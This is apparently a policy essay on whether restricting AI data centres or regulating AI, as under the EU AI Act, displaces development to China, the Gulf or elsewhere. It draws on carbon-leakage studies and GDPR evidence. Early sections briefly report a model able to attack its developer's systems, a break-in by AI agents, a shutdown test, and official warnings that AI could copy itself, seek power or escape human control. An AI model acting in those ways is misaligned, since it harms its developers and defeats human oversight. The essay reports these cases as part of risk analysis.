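Much of the difference in misuse risk therefore comes from the Chinese practice of publishing the weights of leading models. Any company that does this, American or Chinese, faces the same problem and could remove part of it by stopping. MiniMax has moved in that direction by withholding some of M4's abilities from the public version and offering them to selected Chinese research institutions. Ma reports this in the Global Times, a state newspaper with a motive to present Chinese companies as responsible, but the admission that M4 could attack its developer's systems is unflattering to MiniMax.

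For now, Chinese models can do less damage because they are less capable. Shen (2026) reports in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi K3's overall hacking score in the British and American government tests was less than half the average of the top American models. Chinese models will become more dangerous as they improve, and no developer can recall weights it has already published.

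Looser restrictions also help defenders. Hugging Face used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents after more restricted American models were less useful, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

### Chinese rules and official warnings

China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require a company to complete a security assessment and register its algorithm before it offers the public a service that could influence opinion. The service's output must uphold "core socialist values". The measures exempt models not offered to the public in mainland China, so they don't cover the stage at which M4 showed it could attack MiniMax's systems. This focus on public services may help explain why Chinese companies do almost as well as American ones on current harms but much worse on risk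 assessment.

Official guidance has gone further than the binding rules. A September 2024 framework, issued under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, warned that future AI might obtain resources, copy itself and seek power. The 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence. In May 2026 regulators issued guidelines for AI agents, requiring developers to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour. Developers may commission outside safety assessments but don't have to. The third version of the framework, from September 2026, warns of a "self-accelerating trend" in AI and raises the question of whether it could exceed human control.

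Two statements in November 2026 continued this trend. On November 3, China's economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, the Chinese news site ifeng reported. Such standards could cover training and internal use, which the 2023 measures leave out. Later that month, an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an intelligence explosion could produce AI whose goals conflict with what people want, and that humanity might not survive. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment considers this the most strongly worded warning about existential risk to appear in such an authoritative publication. However, the essay doesn't call for slowing down, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy (jacquesthibs, *Trump on superintelligence*, 2026).

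Company practice has changed more slowly than official language. DeepSeek published its policy more than two years after the first official warning about loss of control, and about a week after Concordia's shutdown test. The policy refers to red lines from a framework that Concordia wrote with the Shanghai AI Laboratory, so Chinese safety researchers may have influenced it at least as much as regulators did. The experts behind the Index attributed the Chinese companies' grades largely to regulation, and criticised the companies' reliance on government guidance for existential safety as "complete passivity". The essay *Local detours on a narrow path* cites a 2025 report on Chinese AI safety that calls regulatory enforcement "selective and uneven".

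Chinese companies are still pursuing the technology that *Qiushi* warns about. According to jacquesthibs, Z.ai wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". This is evidence that the warnings have had little effect. It doesn't show that China is unusually reckless, because American companies are also automating AI research.

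### Control by an authoritarian state

The remaining claim is that Chinese government control of the most advanced AI would be a disaster even if its developers managed the technical risks well. Dario Amodei of Anthropic argues that Chinese projects would either suffer the alignment failures that American companies try to prevent or leave China "in a position to militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones.

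Authoritarian control could also do lasting harm without a war. A dictator needs soldiers, police and officials who carry out orders, and regimes have fallen when those people refused. If AI systems could do these jobs, a government could survive without much cooperation from its people, perhaps indefinitely. Better safety practice at Chinese companies wouldn't prevent this, and could even help such a government by making the systems more obedient.

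Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon policy chief, worries in *Peril and Promise in the U.S.-China AI Race* (Chivvis and Kahl, 2025) that if Chinese AI dominates the world market, it will carry the Communist Party's values into other societies and affect how far they give in to surveillance, censorship and propaganda. CAISI's 2025 evaluation offers some support, since DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading party narratives as the American models did. But this influence depends on how many people use Chinese models, and cheap models can spread widely without being the best.

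In *The Race to What?*, the debate teacher and blogger Stefan Bauschard (2026) calls Amodei's argument "more asserted than demonstrated". He agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he asks which capabilities China would lead in, by how much and for how long. He also asks how a better model would turn into military domination, since drones require minerals, factories, energy and trained people as well. And he thinks Amodei contradicts himself by warning that AI may escape human control while assuming that it would faithfully serve the Chinese state.

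The charge of contradiction is the weaker part of the objection, because Amodei presents domination as the danger that remains if China keeps control of its AI. The two dangers are alternatives, though, so the more likely one thinks a loss of control is, the less weight one should give to domination. Bauschard's demand for a mechanism is harder to answer. Amodei names drones but doesn't show how large or lasting a lead China would need. But the factors Bauschard accuses him of neglecting could make the threat worse. China is strong in manufacturing, so it might be able to field more drones than its opponents with AI that only equals theirs.

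The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* objects that the companies building China's most advanced models are civilian, with little or no connection to the military. American officials allege such connections, which Alibaba and Z.ai deny. Civilian ownership offers limited reassurance because Chinese law obliges companies to assist state intelligence work. The essay and Bauschard both warn that racing could cause the conflict it is supposed to prevent. If Beijing believed American companies were close to a decisive advantage, it might move against Taiwan, where the most advanced AI chips are made, before the advantage became permanent.

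An American lead also can't stop the Chinese government from using AI to control its own population, which may not require the best models. The risk of authoritarian control is therefore a reason not to slow down mainly if a slowdown would let China dominate other countries. Amodei himself accepts that democracies can slow down by as much as their lead over China, but no more.

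## Whether blocked projects and their customers move elsewhere

Nobody has a reliable leakage rate for AI, but economists have often estimated one for carbon emissions. Their results suggest which kinds of activity move and how far.

### Lessons from carbon emissions

A carbon price makes it more expensive to produce steel, cement or electricity in the places that adopt it. Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola (2026), in *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems*, found that, on average across 25 modelling studies, increases in emissions elsewhere offset 27% of the cuts in those places. Estimates of this leakage rate ranged from −8% to 90%. A negative rate means that emissions fell elsewhere too, for instance because cleaner technology spread across the border.

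Production relocates when a steelmaker builds its next furnace in a country without a carbon price. Demand shifts when the steelmaker stays put and loses customers to existing foreign mills. Emissions can also leak through energy prices, because if one region burns less coal, coal becomes cheaper and other regions burn more.

Estimates of the leakage rate vary partly because the models test different policies. For every additional 10% of the world's emissions that a policy covers, the estimated rate falls by almost five percentage points. In one of the studies, leakage through lost competitiveness would drop from 28% to 3% if China joined the European Union's efforts. Border taxes and subsidies for exposed industries lower the rate by about nine percentage points. The estimates also depend on the choice of model. *Economic and environmental effects of unilateral climate actions* (2014) reports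 that different assumptions about how easily buyers switch between products can change whether the rate is positive or negative.

Chen and colleagues pooled studies of what happened after governments introduced carbon markets. They found no significant effect on international trade in goods, but companies did shift investment to places without a carbon market. Most of the trade studies cover years when Europe gave vulnerable industries free permits, so the lack of a trade effect may reflect that protection. Investment moved even in response to China's pilot schemes, where the carbon price averaged only $5 a tonne. There is also evidence of leakage between American states. Power companies in states with a carbon market imported more electricity from their neighbours, and in one model California's leakage rate was 45%.

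A planned data centre resembles the investments in these studies because its developer can still choose another site. If the comparison holds, restrictions by a single state should mostly push projects into other states. But the carbon figures can't be used as an AI leakage rate, because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it is emitted, while the danger from a data centre depends on who uses it and for what.

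### Whose border counts

Suppose an American state blocks 1,000 megawatts of planned data centres. Developers rebuild 400 megawatts in another state and 200 in the Gulf. Chinese companies gain some customers and build an extra 50 megawatts in China. Nobody builds the remaining 350. The leakage rate then depends on whether one measures it across the state border or the national border.

| Border | Lost inside (MW) | Gained outside (MW) | Leakage rate |
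|---|---|---|---|
| The state | 1,000 | 650 | 65% |
| The United States | 600 | 250 | 42% |
| The United States and American-run sites in the Gulf | 400 | 50 | 12.5% |

A state legislator who wants to know whether the ban reduced construction overall should look at the 65% figure. The 12.5% figure is more relevant to someone worried about China, provided that American companies actually control the Gulf sites.

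Under the formula from the start of the argument, at a rate of 42%, work abroad must be on average 2.4 times as dangerous as American work for the ban to do net harm. That average covers the Gulf and China, which differ greatly. If work in the Gulf is as dangerous as work in the United States, work in China must be more than eight times as dangerous as American work. If work in the Gulf is twice as dangerous, work in China must be four times as dangerous.

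These rates don't include the loss to the American lead. In this example, the United States ends up with 600 megawatts less, so its lead would shrink even if China built nothing extra.

### The price of a year's delay

In *The Compute Coalition*, published in June, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, model twelve years of costs, taxes and revenue for an illustrative 100-megawatt data centre in each of ten countries. They estimate that the data centre would be worth about $10 billion over its life in the United States, and that delay would reduce that value more than any other cost they compared.

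| Change | Cost to the American site |
|---|---|
| One-year delay | $550 million |
| Electricity prices double | $441 million |
| Loss of typical state tax incentives | $338 million |
| Three-month delay | $178 million |
| 20% tariff on servers, with buyers bearing 60% of it | $172 million |

A year's delay would cost the site only $550 million, even though it would take in nearly $200 million a month when its chips were new, because a delay postpones revenue and costs instead of cancelling them. The model discounts future money at about 6% a year, so a project that starts a year late is worth roughly 5.7% less. The cost is probably higher for a frontier developer, because a rival may use the year to build a better AI model and take its customers.

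Delay gives developers a strong reason to move. A typical project takes 24 months from approval to first operation in the United States, 22 in the United Arab Emirates, 34 in Britain and 42 in Germany. If a one-year moratorium stopped an American project just before approval, the developer could wait and open the site in 36 months. With an approved site in another state, it could open in 24 months and save about $550 million. A project already a year from opening would gain nothing by starting again elsewhere, since it would open in 24 months either way. A short moratorium should therefore drive early projects elsewhere but only delay those close to opening.

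Moving a project is also cheap at an early stage. Computing equipment makes up about 80% of a data centre's capital cost, and its price is much the same everywhere. The chips usually arrive near the end of construction, so a developer that loses a planning vote can send them to another site.

In the model's ranking of countries, a one-year delay drops the United States from second place to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India. However, this assumes a nationwide delay, and most American restrictions are local.

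The model's timelines begin once a project has approval, so they leave out the planning stage, when local opponents often have the most influence. A 100-megawatt site is also too small to train a frontier AI model today, and campuses of a gigawatt or more may be harder to move because they have fewer possible locations. Finally, the model evidently omits things that companies care about. Before the war with Iran, the UAE scored 3.5% higher than the United States, yet the United States had about three-quarters of the world's AI computing capacity in 2025.

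### Where developers have gone

There is less evidence that blocked projects and their customers move elsewhere than the financial case for moving would suggest. Counts of cancelled projects don't show which ones reappeared elsewhere. Phillips-Robins and colleagues attribute the speed of American construction to "jurisdictional arbitrage", meaning that developers avoid political obstacles by choosing friendly states and sites far from large cities. That freedom is shrinking, since legislators have proposed bills to block new data centres even in Virginia, Georgia and Oklahoma, which had welcomed the industry.

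Some developers have responded by looking for land that few people want. *Powering Innovation*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, gives the example of the Stratos Project in Utah, a proposal for up to nine gigawatts on 40,000 acres of remote, dry land. The federal government has also offered four of its properties, in Idaho, Kentucky, South Carolina and Tennessee. CSIS presents these plans as a response to concerns about land, but doesn't identify a blocked project that moved to any of the sites. At full size, Stratos would have almost twice the combined capacity of all 25 projects cancelled in 2025. But proposals that large often shrink or fail, so it is too early to count Stratos as a replacement.

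The clearest report of developers changing country comes from Europe, where some are said to be choosing Belgium over Germany because Germany's grid is congested. OpenAI has large projects in Texas and the UAE, but Phillips-Robins and colleagues don't attribute the UAE project to American opposition. Data centres with American chips are multiplying in South-East Asia and Latin America. Much of that growth would probably have happened without American opposition, because many customers want computing nearby and many governments want data to stay in the country. None of these is a documented case of a developer moving a project abroad after an American town blocked it.

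The Gulf could take some displaced projects, but not all. In March 2026 Iran struck two Amazon data centres in the UAE and damaged a third in Bahrain. By one estimate, the price of $100 million of war insurance in the Gulf then rose nineteen-fold, to $5 million. In the Carnegie model, a prolonged war would put the UAE sixth of the ten countries, 7.8% behind the United States. The Gulf's electricity supply is also limited. Gulf countries generated just over 800 terawatt-hours in total in 2023, compared with 4,300 in the United States, and AI data centres worldwide may need hundreds of terawatt-hours a year by 2030.

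Few blocked projects could move directly to China. Phillips-Robins and colleagues warn that halting American construction would mean "ceding the field to authoritarian competitors", but they accept that China is short of chips rather than land or power. A vote to block projects in Ohio would ease that shortage only if the chips meant for Ohio reached Chinese buyers despite the export controls. The warning makes more sense as a claim about the size of the American lead.

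### Who controls a data centre abroad

A data centre that an American company runs abroad stays largely under American control. Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that the host country doesn't automatically control the models the company trains there, and that it depends on foreign suppliers for chips and model updates. But the host can tax the site, inspect it, insist on local partners or restrict where data goes, and in a crisis it might threaten to shut the site down. The Carnegie researchers worry especially about the Gulf states, which have close ties to China and want AI for surveillance.

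Relocation matters for catastrophic risk mainly because it can change which government can stop dangerous work. It weakens restrictions on sites more than restrictions on companies. An American state can refuse a permit only within its own borders, so it loses its influence when the project leaves. A federal law that regulated American developers directly could still cover what they train in Abu Dhabi, if Congress wrote it that way.

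Chinese models can run on American chips in American-owned data centres. The commentary *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick et al., 2026) describes how these data centres rent capacity to firms that run Chinese models for customers around the world. China has too few chips of its own to serve these customers. At least 16 companies based outside China, including Amazon, offer DeepSeek's latest model.

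In the invented example, some of the 200 megawatts in the Gulf might run Chinese models, so the 12.5% could understate the benefit to China. But some of the original 1,000 megawatts in the United States might also have run Chinese models, in which case blocking them would have taken capacity away from those models too.

### Opposition outside the United States

Developers who look for sites abroad may face protests there too. On November 6, 2026, more than 100 groups began two days of protests in 15 European countries, according to Khanna. Residents have also resisted data centres in Chile, parts of India, the suburbs of Tokyo, Johor in Malaysia and the Indonesian island of Batam. Johor and Batam are close to Singapore, and resistance there could affect projects meant to serve the region.

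Many governments are still competing for the projects. India has promised data centre operators a twenty-year tax holiday, Britain is offering faster grid connections in special zones, and France has prepared twelve sites that already have land permits. Protests close a country to developers only if they change a law or a planning decision, as votes have done in parts of Ohio. So far the foreign opposition looks more likely to raise costs and cause delays than to rule these countries out as alternatives.

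If opposition did spread, the carbon studies suggest that total leakage would fall, because fewer places would accept the displaced work. But the remaining leakage might be more dangerous. Governments in the Gulf and China can override local opposition. Suppose that in the invented example every other American state also refused the projects, and that half of the 400 megawatts went to the Gulf while nobody built the other half. The first state's leakage rate would fall from 65% to 45%, but everything that still moved would go abroad. If opposition also spread to Finland and Canada, developers would have fewer democracies to choose from.

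### American companies and Chinese models

Customers can switch to a rival country's AI models even if no data centre moves there. On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China published a report on American companies that use Chinese open-weight models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). The committees had obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor.

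IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models to help handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and to summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls. It also reports that DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models, and that Anysphere built its main model, Composer 2, on a Moonshot model. Anysphere's use of that model became public only after an outside developer recognised it.

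The chairmen compare these models to equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. Small American telephone carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap, and Congress later paid billions to remove it. DoorDash's experience only partly supports the comparison. The company estimated it would need six months to replace one model embedded in a larger system, but said it could replace the models in most of its other uses almost immediately.

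This use also doesn't necessarily bring Chinese developers much money. Airbnb and DoorDash said they had paid them nothing, since anyone can download the models, and Airbnb runs its copies on servers in the United States. That could change as developers tighten their terms. Bresnick notes that Moonshot already requires companies with over $20 million in annual sales to negotiate with it if they offer its Kimi K3 model. For now, an American company that uses Qwen to summarise support calls adds much more to Alibaba's influence than to its budget for training the next model.

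It is unclear how common such use is. The chairmen call it widespread but hard to track, because free downloads leave no sales record. They also want a national programme to build American open-weight models, which gives them a reason to emphasise the problem. In August, Kulp (2026) found in *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches* that these models were still "far from the norm" in business. An engineer at the consultancy PwC said that clients often asked about them but that he had not seen them used at scale.

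### Whether restrictions or prices drove the switch

Some evidence suggests that restrictions push customers towards China. In early June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to block users outside the United States from its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the company had to halt activities for two weeks before it received limited permission to release Mythos 5. Agence France-Presse then reported growing interest in open models, "especially ones from China" (*US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge*, Hürriyet Daily News), and PYMNTS summarised the same reporting in *Trump AI Restrictions Spur Shift Toward Open-Source Models* (2026). These articles describe interest, which is much weaker evidence than a count of companies that switched.

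The restrictions can't explain how the adoption began, because the committees first wrote to Airbnb and Anysphere in April, about two months before the order to Anthropic. The chairmen attribute the adoption to cost, ease of customisation, performance close to the frontier and the lack of a competitive American alternative. *Cheaper, open and intelligent* (Chan and O'Brien, 2026) also attributes the models' growing popularity in the United States to affordability and efficiency, and the executives Kulp interviewed were trying them because their AI bills had become too high. Nearly 200 startups warned in July that a ban on Chinese open-weight models would kill hundreds of startups (Constantin, 2026, *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI*). They had an interest in exaggerating, but they too were complaining about losing a cheap option.

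American developers have responded to competition from Chinese models on price. OpenAI cut the prices of two of its GPT-5.6 models by 80% and 20%, and Anthropic abandoned a planned increase for one of its own, according to *China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices* (Liu, 2026). The backlash could make such cuts harder by leaving American developers short of compute. But the shortage would also make Chinese models more expensive for companies like Airbnb, which run them on American servers. Chinese models would gain an advantage only if they needed less compute for the same work, or if customers could run them more cheaply abroad.

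An order that withdraws a model is more likely to send customers to Chinese models than a campaign that blocks data centres is. When Anthropic had to cut off its users, they needed a substitute at once, and an open-weight model offered protection against another such order. If new American models were built more slowly, customers would still have the ones they already use. They would have a reason to switch for quality only after Chinese models had caught up, so the risk of losing them depends on how long that would take.

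## What Europe's AI Act shows about lost development

European companies build very few of the most capable AI models, and Europe was already far behind when the European Union passed the AI Act, the first comprehensive law on AI, in 2024. Large parts of the law still don't apply. Even so, many people treat the law as the cause of Europe's lag, and the EU is the usual example of regulation driving AI away.

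### What the Act requires

The Act regulates AI systems by their use. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists nine banned practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work. It also lists high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications, scoring exams, deciding who gets credit and assisting in surgery. Before selling a high-risk system, developers must manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep records, allow for human oversight and show that the system is accurate and secure.

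General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, have separate rules. The legal text, reproduced in INNOQ's *Article 53*, requires developers to document how they trained and tested a model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Free open-source models are exempt from the first two duties but not the other two, according to Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024).

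The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning they are capable enough to cause large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Article 51* presumes this of any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. That threshold is low by the standards of 2026, since five thousand Nvidia B300 chips running at 40% of their top speed would reach it in about a month. Developers of these models must notify the Commission, test the models by attacking them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain good cybersecurity.

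None of these rules limits how large a model can be, or how fast or where a company can train it. The duties apply to anyone who offers a model in the EU. A Californian company has the same duties as a Parisian one and must also appoint a European representative. A developer that leaves Paris for California escapes the Act only if it gives up its European customers, whereas it can avoid a town's refusal to allow a data centre by building elsewhere.

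The Act could still put European start-ups at a disadvantage. A start-up usually sells at home first, so a French company that makes hiring software would have to follow the Act's rules for high-risk systems from its first sale, while an American competitor could grow large before it had to comply. Some founders might leave Europe for that reason.

### Dates and the digital omnibus

The Act entered into force on August 1, 2024, but its duties begin in stages. In July 2026 the EU changed several dates with an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The dates in the table come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, except the date for older models, which comes from WSGR Data Advisor (2026).

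| Date | What begins | Effect of the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | Bans on eight practices | Date unchanged |
| August 2, 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models | Date unchanged |
| August 2, 2026 | Enforcement of the duties on models | Date unchanged |
| December 2, 2026 | Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or child abuse material | New |
| August 2, 2027 | Duties for models already on the market before August 2025 | Date unchanged |
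| December 2, 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit | Postponed by 16 months |
| August 2, 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products | Postponed by 12 months |

The Commission proposed the omnibus on November 19, 2025, and it took effect on July 27, 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. That was six days before most of the high-risk rules would have started. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay mainly to missing technical standards and national authorities that weren't ready. European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first of the standards only in October 2026, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, since updated).

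The omnibus also softens some duties. It narrows the definition of a safety component, so fewer systems count as high-risk. It lets all small and medium-sized companies use a simpler form of quality management, which the original Act allowed only for the very smallest. Companies must still support their staff in learning about AI, but they no longer have to ensure that staff understand it well enough. The legal scholar Raposo, who thinks the Act overregulates, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026).

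Frontier developers got no such relief, because the omnibus did not suspend or defer the duties on general-purpose models, according to the law firm Steptoe. If European lawmakers thought those duties were driving frontier developers away, the omnibus was an obvious chance to ease them.

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, require safety measures, fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover and order a model off the market. It says it prefers to begin with technical discussions. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. By November it was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about their safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

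These dates limit what the Act can have caused so far. In 2025 the Commission couldn't yet fine anyone over a general-purpose model, and no high-risk rule applied. If the Act reduced European investment or research that year, it was because people expected trouble later. That is possible, since investors in a start-up often wait many years for a return, but such an effect is harder to prove than the effect of a rule already in force.

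### Three conditions for leakage

Leakage occurs when activity that would otherwise have happened in Europe happens elsewhere because of the Act. A gap between Europe and America isn't enough to show this. If a start-up closes and nobody replaces it, Europe has lost something, but this isn't leakage because the activity hasn't moved elsewhere. A company that moves to California to be near investors doesn't count either, because the Act didn't cause the move.

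#### Investment

American companies received about three-quarters of the world's AI venture capital in 2025, according to the OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*.

| Where the companies are | AI venture capital received in 2025 | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $194 billion | 75% |
| European Union | $15.8 billion | 6% |
| China | $13.9 billion | 5% |
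| United Kingdom | $13.8 billion | 5% |

Britain is the hardest comparison for defenders of the Act to explain. It is outside the EU and has no equivalent law, and its AI companies received more than five times as much investment per person as those in the EU. Three large deals made up about half of the British total, but even without them Britain would have almost three times the EU's investment per person. However, London was Europe's main centre for venture capital long before the Act, so much of this difference predates it.

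Investment data offer little evidence that capital is fleeing the EU. In 2025, AI companies in the EU received $15.8 billion in venture capital, slightly more than the $14.5 billion that EU investors placed worldwide. S&P Global (2026) found that private equity and venture capital firms based in the EU increased their investment in local AI companies by 83.3% that year, to $6.8 billion, although the number of deals fell from 438 to 392. European firms also invested more in AI companies at home than in American ones. However, AI investment was booming everywhere, and Europe's might have grown faster without the Act.

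The timing also counts against the Act as the main cause. AI World's *AI investment in the west* (2026) tracks the share of venture funding rounds that went to AI companies from 2010 to 2024. In both the United States and the EU, the share peaked at about 7% around 2019 and then declined. The Commission proposed the Act in 2021, after the decline had begun, and the share also fell in the United States, which has no such law. These figures count rounds rather than money, though, so they don't reflect the huge sums a few American companies have raised.

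#### Frontier models and compute

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 50 notable AI models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and two from Europe. France and Britain produced one each, so Britain, which is outside the Act, did no better than France.

The trend looks worse for the Act than the total does, though the law may not be the cause. Earlier editions of the index counted 21 notable models from the EU in 2023 and only three from all of Europe in 2024. Negotiators agreed on the Act in December 2023, so critics could argue that developers gave up once they knew it was coming. But researchers choose the notable models by hand and revise the lists, which makes comparisons between editions unreliable. Leading models also became much more expensive to train in those years, which hurt countries with less capital whatever their laws. And all the major regions released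 fewer notable models in 2025 than in 2024.

Even without the Act, Europe would probably have had few frontier developers. OpenAI and Google were training the leading language models in America before the Commission proposed the Act, and lawmakers added the chapter on general-purpose models only later. DeepMind, the strongest AI laboratory in Europe, was in London, and Google had bought it in 2014. The best example of an ambitious European developer under the Act is the French company Mistral, which raised €1.7 billion in 2025 from investors led by ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines.

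The Act is even less likely to explain Europe's lag in compute. Stanford HAI counts 5,427 data centres in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country. The Act doesn't restrict building data centres, and a developer that trains a model in Texas and sells it in Germany has the same duties as one that trains it in Germany. Developers who avoid Germany because of slow data centre construction or a congested grid aren't responding to the Act.

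#### Companies that moved

Company relocation is the clearest case of activity that began in Europe and continued elsewhere. Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and president of the European Central Bank, reported in *The Future of European Competitiveness* (2024) that close to 30% of Europe's "unicorns" (start-ups that reach a value of over $1 billion) had moved their headquarters abroad, mostly to the United States.

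Draghi's figure covers companies founded between 2008 and 2021 in all kinds of technology. The Act can't have caused departures that happened before it was proposed, and moving a headquarters wouldn't release a company from the Act's duties. To blame the Act, researchers would need to show that after 2021 AI companies, especially those with high-risk products, began to leave faster than other start-ups.

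#### Products that arrived late

Europeans have had to wait for several AI products, mostly because of laws other than the AI Act. Apple released Apple Intelligence in the United States in October 2024 and brought it to iPhones in the EU about five months later, blaming the delay on the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. Meta postponed its AI assistant in Europe in 2024 after the Irish privacy regulator objected to its plans to train on users' posts, and released it in March 2025.

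A late launch is also a poor example of leakage, because no research moved. Apple and Meta developed these products in America and would have done so regardless of Europe's laws. Europeans got them some months late, and the companies lost some sales.

### Why Europe trailed before the Act

Draghi's report appeared a month after the Act entered into force, and most of his explanations for Europe's weakness are much older than the Act. One is a lack of venture capital. Funds in the EU raised only 5% of the world's total, compared with 52% in the United States. The 5% covers all technology and is close to the 7% of the world's AI venture capital that EU investors provided in 2025. If the Act were the main obstacle, Europe's share of AI investment should be much smaller than its share of other venture capital.

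Figures from the technology investor Prosus show that the shortage is mainly in late-stage funding. At the earliest stage, European AI companies raised $3.6 billion and American ones $4.9 billion. At the latest stage, European companies raised $11.6 billion and American ones $141 billion. Europe starts plenty of companies but can't pay for their growth, and American investors often step in. Prosus invests in European start-ups and has an interest in better conditions for them, but its account agrees with Draghi's.

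Energy affects compute most directly, and Draghi found that European companies paid two to three times as much for electricity as American ones. Fragmentation makes it hard for a European company to expand into neighbouring countries, because each has its own language, tax system and company law. The International Monetary Fund has estimated that barriers between EU countries are equivalent to a tariff of about 110% on services. Economists dispute how to calculate such figures, but even a much lower one would seriously handicap a company competing with American companies that can sell to 340 million people at home.

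Europe has also lost researchers to American companies for years. Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year. These figures cover movement from the whole world, so they don't show how many Europeans stayed at home. But such a steep fall makes it unlikely that the Act has driven many researchers to America.

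Draghi does fault regulation. He counted about 100 EU laws on technology and more than 270 regulators of digital networks, and he listed the AI Act among the rules that burden small companies. In September 2025 he called for a pause in the Act's high-risk rules until their drawbacks were clearer, and the Commission proposed one two months later. His view is compatible with the evidence that the Act isn't the main cause of lost development, because the Act could be a minor burden and still be worth changing.

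Researchers could measure the Act's effect by comparing start-ups within Europe. Companies that make hiring or credit software face the high-risk rules, while companies that use AI in games mostly don't. If the Act deters investors, funding for the hiring and credit companies should have fallen behind funding for the games companies after 2021, and by more than it did in America. The gap should then have narrowed after November 2025, when investors learned that the rules would probably start late.

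### What happened after Europe's data protection law

Economists have made such comparisons for the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018 and restricts what organisations can do with personal data. The GDPR is the best-measured precedent for the AI Act.

In a working paper first published in 2018, Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture investment in EU and US technology start-ups before and after the EU's data protection law, GDPR, took effect. The number of weekly deals in the EU fell by 17.6% relative to the United States, and the average deal shrank by 39.6%. The comparison accounts for changes that affected both places, such as a worldwide fall in share prices, but not for other changes that affected only one. The study also covers just a few months after the law took effect, when investors may have been waiting to see how regulators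 would behave.

This design also can't distinguish lost investment from leaked investment. Suppose that start-ups in the EU and the United States each raise $100 million a month. If the law eliminates $20 million of European investment, the EU falls $20 million behind the United States. If the law instead moves $10 million from the EU to the United States, the EU falls to $90 million and the United States rises to $110 million, so the gap is again $20 million. The leakage rate is zero in the first case and 100% in the second, but the study's estimate would be the same.

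Rebecca Janssen and colleagues followed 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019 for *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022). They found that GDPR led about a third of the available apps to leave and that launches of new apps fell by half. They estimate that, in the long run, consumers got about a third less benefit from apps than they would have without the law.

These effects are very large, but Google's store serves most of the world, so Janssen and colleagues had no similar group of apps unaffected by the law. Their estimate of exits depends on the change over time, and other changes to the store in 2018 could account for part of it. Many of the apps that left also had few users. The apps disappeared for everyone, which is a real loss from regulation, but the leakage argument implies the opposite, that they would have moved to America.

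Mert Demirer and colleagues come closest to measuring compute. Using records from a cloud computing provider, they found that two years after the GDPR took effect, European firms stored 26% less data and did 15% less computing than similar American firms. Again, this is a difference between the two places, and it concerns ordinary business computing, which needs far less hardware than training a frontier model.

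All three studies support the claim that European regulation can reduce European activity. The AI Act's effect on frontier development should be smaller, because the GDPR applies to nearly every company that handles personal data, while the Act's rules on systemic risk apply to a few very rich ones. Its high-risk rules are more like the GDPR because they will apply to thousands of smaller companies. If those companies suffer as app developers did, Europe could lose many useful products without reducing the danger from frontier AI.

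### Foreign companies that follow European rules

European law can also change what companies do in other countries, which the legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the Brussels effect. A foreign company that wants European customers has to follow European rules, and it may apply them everywhere because running two versions of a product costs more than running one. The leakage rate would then be negative, as it is in some studies of carbon emissions.

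Frontier safety rules could well have this effect. A developer usually tests a model once, before releasing it worldwide, so safety tests done for Europe protect Americans too. Companies can more easily confine other duties to Europe, for example by adding a label or blocking a feature only for users there.

The code of practice gives a rough test of whether foreign companies will accept Europe's rules. The Commission published it in July 2025 as a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the rules on general-purpose models. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed all of it, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. No Chinese developer has signed. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and accused the rest of "overreach", according to TechInformed. Meta refused to sign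 any of it, claiming that the code restricts innovation, as Kroet (2025) reported.

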